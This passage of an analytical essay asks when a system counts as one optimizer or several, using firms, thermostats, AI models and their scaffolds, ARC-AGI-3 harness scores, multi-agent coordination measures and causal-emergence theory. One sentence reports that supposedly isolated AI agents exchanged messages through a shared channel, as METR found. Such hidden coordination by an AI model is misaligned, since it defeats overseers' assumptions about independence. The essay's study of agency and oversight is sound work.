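List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons consistently can have judgments of its own, which we can't infer from its members' judgments on the same question. If the firm votes on the conditions, it launches a product that two of its three employees oppose. An observer who recorded the employees' views on the conditions could predict this decision exactly, but one who recorded only their views on the launch might conclude that something other than the employees was steering the firm. So the dilemma is a good argument against treating a firm's judgment as an average of its members' judgments, but it doesn't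 show that the firm is an extra optimizer.

The employees may also have reason to vote dishonestly. If Ben mainly wants to prevent the launch, he can lie and say that the product doesn't work. That leaves only Ana saying that it does, so the launch fails. If the firm voted only on the launch, he would have no reason to lie. His vote on the first question therefore depends on how the firm will use it, so the adaptation test still counts him as a separate optimizer while he takes part in the firm's decision.

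### When everyone has to agree

A group that acts only when all its members agree may have no single utility function. Suppose two partners, Ana and Ben, run a firm and can move its office only if both agree. Ana prefers any office in Leeds to one in York, while Ben prefers York. Both prefer a cheap lease in Leeds to an expensive one.

If the office is on the expensive lease in Leeds, they agree to switch to the cheap one. If it's in York, Ben refuses to move to the cheap Leeds office. If it's on the expensive lease in Leeds, Ana refuses to move to York. Suppose that one function U ranked the three offices and that the firm moved whenever a move would raise U. The two refusals would then require

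U(expensive Leeds) ≥ U(York) ≥ U(cheap Leeds),

but the switch of leases requires U(cheap Leeds) to be higher than U(expensive Leeds). No function meets both requirements. Yet nobody can exploit the firm by leading it in a circle and charging it for each move, because every move it makes is an improvement for both partners.

One objection is that such groups seem to lack a utility function only because their choices depend on an internal state that the record leaves out. Suppose a company's bread division needs flour and its sweets division needs sugar, and an outsider offers two sacks of sugar for one of flour. The company refuses if the bread division owns the flour and accepts if the sweets division does. Someone who records only the company's total stocks sees it sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same offer with the same stocks. If the record also includes which division owns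 each sack, the choices no longer conflict, because the company can then have preferences about which division gets what.

This works for the flour but not for the office. The office's present location is already on record and lets us predict every refusal, but the three offices still can't be ranked. More detail about who gains and who loses doesn't always help either. Suppose Ana would lose 1 and Ben would gain 2 from one deal, while Ana would gain 3 and Ben would lose 2 from another. They reject each deal when it comes up alone, because one of them would lose. If they had accepted both, Ana would have been 2 better off and Ben no worse off.

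A stronger objection is that sensible partners would share the gains. They could accept both deals and have Ana give Ben 1, leaving each of them 1 better off. Similarly, if moving from York to the cheap Leeds office is worth 5,000 a year to Ana and costs Ben 3,000, she can pay him 4,000 a year to agree. With such payments, the firm ends up in that office wherever it starts, and it behaves as a single optimizer of the total value to the two partners.

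The partners still have to find out what the move is worth to each of them, agree on a price, and trust each other to keep paying. Coase thought firms existed to avoid costs like these. Moving from York would gain the partners 2,000 a year in total, so the office stays there if negotiating and enforcing the agreement costs more than that.

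## Is an AI model an optimizer apart from its scaffold?

A division can run for a day without the rest of its firm, but a language model can't write a sentence without other software. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed. In one step, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all tokens so far; θ),

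where θ stands for the weights. Other software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete. A call is this whole loop, from prompt to finished reply. It leaves the weights as they were, so the next call starts with no trace of this one unless someone puts the earlier text back in.

The scaffold supplies functions that the model lacks between calls. It stores earlier text, selects how much of it to send back, runs any tools the model requests, and ends the run when some condition holds or after a set number of calls. Some scaffolds also send each reply to a second model for checking. Tufa Labs built a scaffold called the Duck for playing unfamiliar puzzle games. According to the ARC Prize foundation, it turns the state of the game into Python variables, and a small language model then repeatedly reasons, runs code,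 takes an action and reads the result.

### One repair, three boundaries

Suppose a scaffold sends a model a program that crashes, with an instruction to fix it. The model returns an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the program and sends back any error message. The scaffold stops when the program runs without crashing or after 20 calls to the model. Whether the model and the scaffold are two optimizers depends on where we draw the boundary.

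If the boundary encloses only the weights, the model's state is constant, so it shares no information with the scaffold's state, and knowing it can't improve a forecast of what the scaffold will do next. With observation alone, both the statistical test and the influence test classify the two as separate. Swapping in different weights reveals that the model does influence the scaffold, because both the edits and the error messages change.

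If we widen the boundary to include both the running model and its scaffold for the whole job, the model's state is the reply it is writing and the scaffold's state is the stored history. Each state depends on the other.

The widest boundary also includes the process that trains the model and the programmers who maintain the scaffold. If a new version of the programming language makes the usual edits fail, the developer can retrain the model and the programmers can rewrite the scaffold. We assume that both want as many programs repaired as possible.

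| What the boundary encloses | Influence test | Statistical test | Adaptation test | Objective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, with the scaffold outside | Separate if we only watch, joined if we intervene | Separate | Joined | Joined |
| The model at work and its scaffold, for one job | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Both, with training and programmers, for several months | Joined | Joined | Separate | Joined |

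As with tools, "joined" under the adaptation test means only that the pair doesn't contain two processes that adapt. The objective test joins the pair in every row because a single goal, a working program, explains both the edits and the repeated runs, and we can't split that goal into a part for each. If the programmers earned money for every call, though, they would have a reason to make repairs take longer, and the objective test would count two optimizers in the last row.

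### Does a frozen model adapt?

A training process counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't. A language model during a conversation seems to be an exception.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the same definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat fails the last two conditions. A robotic gripper that updates its own settings after each failed grasp meets all three. They say language models have "contextual" adaptation, meaning that a model adjusts its replies to the conversation so far without changing its weights.

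Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what we call the policy. Let f be the fixed function that the weights compute, h the transcript so far and o what the model sees now. In round t, the model acts by the rule

π_t(o) = f(h_t, o).

The function f never changes, but π_t can change whenever the transcript grows. Suppose a model plays a game with two buttons, and only the left one pays. After 50 rounds someone swaps the buttons' payoffs, and after a few losses the model switches to the right button. If an episode is one round, the model's rule has changed and it passes the adaptation test, but if an episode is the whole conversation, the rule is f, which hasn't changed.

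Kenton and colleagues' own procedure supports the first reading, because the swapped wires, like the changes in their mouse experiment, last through many rounds. Their remark about frozen policies therefore seems right for a policy that reacts only to its current observation, but wrong for a language model that has learned in training to use its transcript and has a long enough one.

The transcript, though, is part of the scaffold. If the scaffold deletes it after every round, the model, with the same weights, will keep pressing the left button. Within one long reply the model can respond to what it has already written, but between calls only the model and transcript together adapt.

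### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The same action can have different effects in different games, which makes the benchmark close to a direct test of adaptation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports how one model did in two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue.

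Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. These scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting in both, Astra scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
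| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These percentages measure how efficiently the AI plays compared with humans, not the share of games it solves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained when the benchmark came out that the score for a level is the ratio of the human action count to the AI's, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A player that takes twice as many actions as the human standard gets a quarter of the credit. Rediscovering a rule takes extra actions, so it lowers the score sharply.

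An earlier experiment by OpenAI suggests that this was happening. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

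TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, and concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. How much more depends on the order of the changes. Moving from no effort in the Standard harness to maximum effort in the Provider Adapter raises the score by 63.4 points. If we change the harness first, it accounts for 61.5 of these points and reasoning for 1.9. If we raise the effort first, reasoning accounts for 27.5 and the harness for 35.9. This is partly because scores can't exceed 100 percent, which leaves extra reasoning almost no room to help in the better harness. But dividing the credit here is the same problem as dividing it between two thermostats, so we can't attribute the headline gap of 37 points to the harness alone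 or the 62.7 percent to the model alone.

The gap shows that performance depends on both parts jointly, but not that the harness is an optimizer. Otto would also do much worse without his notebook, even though the notebook doesn't steer anything. A harness that only stores and shortens text doesn't steer the game either.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't isolate the model either. When OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize defended the Standard harness as a way to compare all models through the same minimal interface, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. If so, a harness that discards the reasoning disrupts those models more than it would disrupt a model whose training never relied on retained reasoning.

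Later results show that which of two leading models plays better can depend on the scaffold, so their ranking isn't a property of the models alone. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in the Standard harness Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores from November 2026, GPT-6.2 comes first with 100 percent, while Fable 5.2 has 97.72 and Argon 97.46. The list doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Argon match the Provider Adapter runs that Faisal reports.

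### When the scaffold does some of the optimizing

Some scaffolds contain their builders' understanding of a task as well as a memory. In March 2026, researchers working with Duke University tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-built harness. The Decoder reports that it scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness suited and zero on an unfamiliar one. The builders had put their own understanding of the first game into the software, and neither the software nor the model could replace it when the game changed. By the adaptation test, the builders deserve much of the credit for the 97.1 percent. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model and not the people who prepared it.

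Astra can also build parts of its own scaffold. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. ARC Prize advises reading these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

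Unlike a stored transcript, a route-finding program searches possible plans for one that scores well, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It has a target and will find another route if the map it receives has a new wall, but its rule stays fixed until Astra rewrites it. The scaffold therefore contains an optimizer under the search-based definition, but under the adaptation test only the model together with its record qualifies.

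### Do several copies act as one?

A scaffold can run many copies of one model at once. Like the two copies of the square-root program, these copies can be separate by the influence test and still be statistically dependent. Suppose half of all programs are easy for the model to repair and half are hard, and it repairs 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. If two copies receive the same randomly chosen program, both succeed 41 percent of the time. If their results were independent, both would succeed 25 percent of the time. Their results are independent given whether the program is easy or hard.

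The assumption that agents have no contact may be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared channel in July 2026, so the assumption that they were independent no longer held.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl asked when a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. His agents played a game in which each guessed a number and the group tried to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. They couldn't talk to each other, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If ten agents respond to "too low" by adding one each, the total jumps by ten and may pass the target, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

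One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own future with how well its members do. Let V be some aggregate of the group, such as the total, let Xₖ be the state of member k, and let V′ be the aggregate a moment later. The measure is

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′).

If Ψ is positive, the aggregate carries information about its own future that we can't get by adding up what each member reveals separately.

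Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three conditions. With plain instructions, groups showed little alignment between agents but strong synergy over time, meaning that the agents' joint past predicted more than their separate pasts did. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented each other and served the goal. Riedl reports that baselines without coordination don't explain these patterns.

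The result for plain instructions is a reason to treat synergy over time as weak evidence that the agents are working together. Each guess depends on the last feedback, and the feedback depends on everyone's guesses, so the scaffold alone links each agent's future to the whole group's past. The changes between conditions are better evidence. They aren't flips, though, because new instructions change what the agents do.

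Choosing a different aggregate for the same record can flip the verdict. Suppose two copies each answer "heads" or "tails" every round. The scaffold tosses a coin to decide the first copy's answer, then tells the second copy to match it if their last answers matched and to differ if they didn't. Across many such pairs, half of them matching, let V be whether the two answers match. V's current value gives one bit of information about its next value, and neither answer alone gives any, so Ψ is 1. If V is instead the first copy's answer, nothing predicts its next value, so Ψ is 0.

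The measure can also miss a group that acts in unison. If two copies keep repeating the same answer and the aggregate V is that answer, V predicts one bit of its own future. Each copy also predicts that bit, so Ψ = 1 − 2 = −1. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the copies act separately.

### Subagents inside a model

The same question arises within a single set of weights. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, Pᵢ, and let the agent value an outcome o at log Pᵢ(o). Agents combine by multiplying their distributions, each raised to the power of its weight:

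P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂.

They require every member to expect more value from the group's distribution than from its own.

Suppose a model can give a plain answer, a joke or a lecture. One subagent gives these probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, and the other gives 90, 2 and 8 percent. With equal weights, the group's probabilities are about 92, 4 and 4 percent. Each subagent's average value rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the plain answer, which both prefer, becomes more likely, and this gain outweighs the loss from its second choice becoming less likely.

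Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that such an agreement is impossible with only two outcomes. The group's probability for the first outcome then lies between the members' own, so it can't move further towards each member's favourite. They also prove that simply averaging the distributions never benefits every member, however many outcomes there are.

Their condition determines when a set of subagents has reason to combine, but the group's behaviour doesn't reveal which subagents it contains. Suppose one subagent assigns probabilities of 91, 6.5 and 2.5 percent to three outcomes, and another assigns 91, 2.5 and 6.5 percent. They combine into nearly the same distribution as before, and both gain from it too. Replacing one subagent with two copies of it that share its weight leaves the result unchanged. So we can't determine how many subagents produced a model's output, even from a complete record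 of that output.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worthwhile to look for agents made up of smaller agents. In a 2024 post called *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that alignment research needs a theory of how agents form larger agents, to complement game theory's account of agents on the same level. On this view, the first AI with general human-level ability may be a composite, like a human mind. A larger agent can also have less agency than its members, as a university's tea appreciation society does.

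Critics answer that describing one human mind as several agents explains little, and that the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. They expect AI systems built from language models to have separate components with different abilities, but they don't expect those components to be much like agents.

For scaffolds, an experiment can decide between these views one component at a time. Suppose one model writes reports and a second rejects the bad ones. If we tell the second model to reject anything over a page, and it keeps rejecting long reports however the writer rearranges them, then treating it as an optimizer with its own target predicts what the pair will produce. The experiment is much harder for subagents inside the weights, because researchers haven't yet agreed on which numbers to alter.

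## Is any description the right one for deciding?

In every case so far, someone had to choose variables, a boundary and a time scale before a test could give a verdict. Abel and colleagues think that whether a system is an agent also depends on such choices, and that nothing makes one choice correct. They describe the choices as "arbitrary commitments that we collectively call a reference frame".

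Under the definition they use, an agent has to meet all four of the conditions below, so if even one of them holds only relative to some commitment, agency does too. They argue that this is true of all four conditions.

- **Boundary.** A learning program might include its random-number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A bird flaps its own wings. To tell such cases apart, we need a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues had already shown that what their procedure finds depends on the model's variables.
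- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face the same problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They need a further principle to decide which rewards count as meaningful goals.
- **Adaptation.** As with the household robot, whether a fixed rule adapts depends on which changes count.

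Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

The argument shows that we have to make choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Two of its four claims are only that at least two frames give different answers, which is compatible with one of the frames being much better. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) takes a more moderate view of causal models. It accepts that nature provides no uniquely correct set of variables, but holds that modellers can still defend some choices and criticize others.

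*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for agency in laws that belong to the agent itself and hold at a coarse-grained level, and it rejects starting from an observer's stance. But someone still has to show which coarse-grained level has such laws, so this approach also needs a way to choose between descriptions.

### Like velocity or like constellations?

Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but nobody can set it at will. If a passenger walks forward at one metre per second on a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. The number of constellations, by contrast, is a convention. Astronomers recognize 88 because a committee chose that number, and it could have chosen 50 without making a mistake.

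An independence verdict is like velocity in one respect. Suppose a linear system follows dx/dt = −Ax, and we switch to new variables y = Mx. Then

dy/dt = −(MAM⁻¹)y.

The influence test is whether the off-diagonal entries are zero. For the two leaky rooms, both entries are −0.5 when the variables are the room temperatures, and zero when the variables are the total and the gap. Once someone has chosen the variables, the test determines the verdict, so two people who use different variables can work out each other's verdicts.

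We need the whole matrix A for the conversion, though, because the verdict in one description doesn't determine the verdict in another. The leaky rooms are joined when we describe them by their temperatures, whether the cool room's gain is 1 or 3, but switching to the total and the gap separates them only when the gains are equal. Coarse-graining is worse, because we can't recover the detailed description from the coarse one.

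In one case from quantum theory, the number of agents changes by a known rule. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) considers experiments in which the order of Alice's and Bob's actions isn't fixed, and treats an observer as a suitable grouping of inputs and outputs. From Alice's perspective, Bob can appear as two components, which aren't independent agents. A transformation to Bob's frame turns them into one. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) uses a similarly minimal definition, so dividing the same quantum system differently produces different agents. Neither definition requires a goal, so these agents needn't be optimizers.

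In classical mechanics, the laws take the same form in every frame that moves at a constant velocity, so physicists know which frames are on an equal footing. We have no comparable rule for the descriptions we use to judge independence. Once we state the description, the verdict is as objective as a velocity in a stated frame. But choosing the description will be much like choosing how to group stars into constellations, unless something favours one description over the others.

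### Variables that someone can set separately

The philosopher James Woodward argues that variables should be chosen to suit a goal, and that some serve the goal of causal explanation better than others. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven criteria that Woodward proposed. Among other things, it should be clear what would happen if someone changed the variable, changing it should have unambiguous effects, and changing it should be possible whatever the values of the other variables.

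*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example where the last rule fails. It divides a person's day into four activities whose hours must add up to 24. Nobody can set all four to seven hours, or change one and leave the other three alone. If the person moves an hour from one activity to another, we can't say which of the two she intervened on.

Total cholesterol breaks the rule about unambiguous effects. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart attacks, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents them, so the effect of raising the total depends on which part rises. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that the total is unsuitable as a cause. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, add that ill-defined variables can make standard causal inference methods give wrong results.

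The net output of the two integral thermostats has the same defect. Setting it to zero could mean setting both machines to zero or both to 60 units. The room stays at 20 degrees for another 30 hours if both are at zero, but soon starts to warm if both are at 60, because the cooler is already at its limit. Woodward's criteria therefore favour recording the two outputs separately, which makes it possible to see that there are two machines.

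But a variable can meet these criteria and still have equally good rivals. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles at positions P₁ and P₂ and redescribes them with

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6. That is one change in the original description and two in the new one. But setting C to 4 and leaving D at 8 puts the particles at 0 and 4, which is one change in the new description and two in the original. In each description, either variable can be changed while the other stays fixed. *Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear structural equation models, a standard type of causal model.

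One answer is to choose the variables that match the equipment people actually have. With a portable heater in each room, someone can warm either room directly but must use both heaters to change the total without changing the gap, which favours using the room temperatures. A central boiler that warms both rooms equally would change only the total, and a fan that moves heat from one room to the other would change only the gap, so that equipment favours using the total and the gap. This works, but the answer depends on the controls, so people with different controls can reasonably use different variables.

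The criteria also leave the level of detail open. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that Woodward's earlier account of explanation doesn't constrain variables enough, so either it gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or it supports ones that are too abstract. "Something holds the room at 20 degrees" might be too abstract. It's true whether the room has one thermostat, two opposing thermostats, or a heater and a wall adjoining a cellar, so we can't use it to count the optimizers.

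### Variables with a place of their own

Another way to choose between Spirtes's two descriptions is to prefer variables that belong to separate regions of space. P₁ and P₂ meet this test, but C and D each involve both particles. Changing C without changing D would require adjusting both particles at the same moment by matching amounts. Spirtes points out that no reliable mechanism could do this on demand, because it would have to send a signal between the particles faster than light.

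Still, he doubts that preferring local variables helps much. The standard theory predicts what follows from a change whether or not anyone can reliably produce that change. Many variables also don't have separate locations. A person's IQ and personality aren't in different parts of her, and a country's inflation and GDP aren't in different places.

A defender could answer that we should use location wherever it's available. That gives a clear verdict for two sealed rooms, but it only partly settles the case of the opposing thermostats. The machines hang in different places, so each output has its own location, but both machines act on the same air. We can use location to establish that there are two machines, but not whether they are independent optimizers. Subagents inside a model's weights don't even have separate machines to locate.

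### The shortest description that predicts well

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested judging descriptions by how useful they are for prediction, so that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. Abel and colleagues mention that this could become a formal principle for selecting frames. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett connected predictive usefulness with compression, counting a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing them item by item.

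To apply this, we add the length of a description to the length of the corrections it needs:

total length = L(description) + L(corrections).

The one-thermostat description of the two integral thermostats is exact until the cooler reaches its limit after 30 hours. Suppose that describing both machines takes 40 more bits, and that correcting the one-thermostat description takes five bits for each hour past the 30th. Then the one-thermostat description is shorter overall for records under 38 hours, and the two-thermostat description is shorter for longer ones. The verdict therefore depends on how long the observer watches, but once she has the record, she can't choose the verdict.

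The most serious objection is that a description's length depends on the vocabulary available. If a language has words for the total and the gap but none for the room temperatures, the shortest description of two leaky rooms will probably use the total and the gap, but in another language it might not.

Any general-purpose programming language can include a translator of fixed length for any other, so as the record grows, a description that needs fewer corrections will eventually be shorter in either language. But the room temperatures predict exactly as well as the total and the gap, so neither description needs fewer corrections, and the difference in their lengths never exceeds the translator's length, however long the record. We can therefore use compression to detect when a coarse description has left out something important, but not to choose between two complete descriptions of the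 same system.

Dennett thought that two observers might find different patterns in the same noisy data, one simpler and one more accurate, and that both patterns could be real.

### The level where causes are strongest

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes choosing the level of description by the strength of its causes. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) asks what caused a thermostat to read 20 degrees. The positions and speeds of all the air particles would let us predict the reading. But many other arrangements of particles would have produced it too, so the room's temperature was necessary for the reading and the particular arrangement was not.

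Hoel and colleagues introduced this theory in 2013 with a measure called effective information, or EI. Take a system with n states. Set it to each state equally often, and let C be the state we set and E the state that follows. Then

EI = I(C; E) = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 when each state has only one possible next state, and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally likely overall, and 1 when every state leads to the same next state.

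Suppose two pumps supply a building, and the water pressure also powers their controller. Every hour the controller picks at random whether to run the first pump, the second or both. If both pumps stop, the controller loses power and they stay off.

The detailed description has four states. If we set each equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is two bits. Knowing the present state reduces that uncertainty to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the three states in which at least one pump is running, and to zero for the state in which both are off. The average is 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

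In the coarse description we record only whether there is water. Water is always followed by water and no water by no water, so EI is 1 bit. The coarse description therefore has the higher EI, and under Hoel's original theory we should treat the pumps as a single water supply.

The coarse description has more shared information here because the interventions differed. We turned everything off a quarter of the time in the detailed description and half the time in the coarse one. If we turn everything off a quarter of the time in both, the shared information is 0.81 bits in both, and the coarse description has no advantage. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which coarse-graining can't increase shared information for the same interventions.

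Hoel recommends treating all states equally, though he acknowledges that critics have objected to this. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. But his revised theory can identify gains from a coarse description without this assumption. One version of its measure is determinism minus degeneracy, without the factor log₂ n, and a coarse description adds something whenever it raises this measure.

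The table compares the measures when all states of each description are set equally often. The second system is the pair of AI copies whose answers are random but always keep matching or always keep differing. The third is the pair of sealed rooms, each either comfortable or not.

| Detailed description | Coarse description | EI, detailed | EI, coarse | Revised measure, detailed | Revised measure, coarse |
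|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pumps are running | Whether there is water | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Both copies' answers | Whether the answers match | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Which rooms are comfortable | How many are comfortable | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the first two rows, the coarse description does better on the revised measure. In the third, treating the rooms separately does better on both measures. The second row shows why Hoel revised the theory. He gives a similar example with eight states in two groups of four, where the coarse description is perfectly deterministic and the detailed one is noisy, but the coarse description's EI is no higher.

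The revision still doesn't fully answer the objection about interventions. When all the pumps are off a quarter of the time in both descriptions, the revised measure rises from 0.41 in the detailed description to 0.81 in the coarse one. But the shared information is 0.81 bits in both. The measure rises only because it divides this by the most information each description could carry, which is two bits for four states and one bit for two. This may be a reasonable way to compare how reliable the causes are at each level, but it doesn't show that the coarse level contains causal information that the detailed one lacks.

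Other critics object to the coarse variables. *Causal Emergence* (2022), an assessment of a 2017 article by Hoel, argues that interventions on these variables are significantly ambiguous, as they are for total cholesterol. It also finds that the result of leaving out a variable and grouping states can depend on which is done first. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* notes that the original theory didn't penalize a coarse description for failing to predict its own future, and that later work required coarse states to predict detailed ones accurately enough. Hoel's 2025 version discards coarse descriptions whose dynamics don't match those of the detailed system. In *A Primer on Causal Emergence*, he replies to the physicist Scott Aaronson, whose criticisms he thinks reflect a misunderstanding of the theory.

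In the revised theory, Hoel also replaces the one right level with the set of all contributing levels, which he now thinks describes a system best. He follows a path from the detailed description to a coarse one and credits each step with the gain it brings. In one eight-state example, the detailed level scores 0.66 and coarser ones add 0.33. The shares depend on the path, and he says combining paths is still an open problem. He suggests Shapley values, which average over the orders in which contributions can be added, much as the geometric mean did for the two thermostats' protection from the weather.

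Researchers can use the theory to compare systems even if it doesn't select one level. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study of protein networks in more than 1,800 species that generally found larger gains from coarse descriptions in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But a gain is not evidence that a system has goals, so even if the coarse description of the pumps is best, we still need a separate test to decide whether the water supply is an optimizer.

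### The description that suits the question

We could also choose the description to suit the question. A room with two opposing proportional thermostats can be described in three compatible ways, depending on what we want to know. To predict how the room will respond to a slightly colder day, we can treat the two as a single thermostat with a set point of 20. To predict the electricity bill, we need a description that includes both machines. To stop the waste, we need to know who chose the set points.

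People can change the verdict by asking a different question, but that doesn't make the verdict arbitrary. Once someone asks about the electricity bill, the room determines which descriptions predict it, whatever she hopes to find. Two people can reach different verdicts because one asked about the temperature and the other about the bill, without disagreeing about the room.

A harder problem is that people may not know which description suits their question. Someone who wants only to forecast the temperature of the room with integral thermostats has no reason to ask about the second machine until the one-thermostat description fails. To discover the failure sooner, she would have to test the description under other conditions, such as starting both machines close to their limits.

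Practical limits also affect which variables modellers choose. Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only people who want causal explanations, and that the available data, measurements and mathematical methods restrict every modeller. On this view, the variables in a successful model are the best of those someone could use, so the model's success is weak evidence that they are the natural ones. If a building has a thermometer and no power meters, its manager will describe one thermostat because she can measure only the temperature.

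### Verdicts that hold in every description

We could accept only the verdicts that hold under every description, instead of choosing one description. Jiang's guarantee for a learning program is similar, since it uses only quantities that don't depend on where we draw the boundary.

If every linear change of variables is admissible, the influence test can't determine whether the two leaky rooms are independent, because they are joined in one description and separate in another. The same is true of two sealed rooms whose thermostats have different gains. Every linear description of the leaky rooms implies that the system has two rates of recovery, 1 and 2 per hour, and that some pair of variables separates it. This is useful information, but it doesn't establish whether the rooms are separate.

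When there are fewer descriptions to compare, more verdicts hold under all of them. We considered three boundaries for the model that repairs programs: its weights, the model at work, and the model with its training. If we can intervene, the model and its scaffold count as joined under all three boundaries by both the influence test and the objective test. The verdicts of the statistical and adaptation tests change with the boundary. If we observe power steering on two time scales without intervening, only the adaptation test gives the same verdict on both.

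The problem with this approach is that someone has to choose which descriptions go on the list. A long list yields no verdict, and a list with one entry makes every verdict hold trivially. So the approach can't replace reasons for preferring some descriptions, but it can show how much depends on those reasons. Saying where a verdict holds is often more informative than withholding it. For the leaky rooms, we could report that the influence test separates the total from the gap, whatever their scale, and joins every other pair of linear variables.

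### What a report of independence must state

No criterion selects one description for every purpose, so a verdict is usable only if it is stated with its frame. A frame with six entries is enough for most purposes.

The variables and the boundary determine which two processes the verdict is about. The time scale sets how long we allow for an effect to appear. *A Matter of Time* argues that claims about agency in general also need a time scale, partly because the parts that sustain a living thing decay and regenerate at different speeds. The test defines "separate". An entry for the objective test must include which objectives are allowed, and one for the adaptation test must include what counts as a change of rule. Listing the available interventions makes clear whether someone only watched or also changed something. The tolerance sets how weak an influence has to be before we ignore it,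 since few real processes have no effect on each other.

Here is a report for the original pair of opposing thermostats, with proportional control, unit gains and a sealed room. At the start, the room is at 20 degrees and each machine is producing two units.

| Entry | The two thermostats |
|---|---|
| Variables | Air temperature, heater output and cooler output |
| Boundary | Each machine with its own sensor and dial; the air, the walls and the designers are outside both |
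| Time scale | Three hours after each intervention |
| Test | Influence: does changing one machine's output change the other's? |
| Interventions available | Fixing either machine's output by hand, with both dials left alone |
| Tolerance | Ignore a response below 0.1 units for each unit of change |
| Result | Raising either output from two units to three raises the other by 0.95 units |
| Verdict | Joined |

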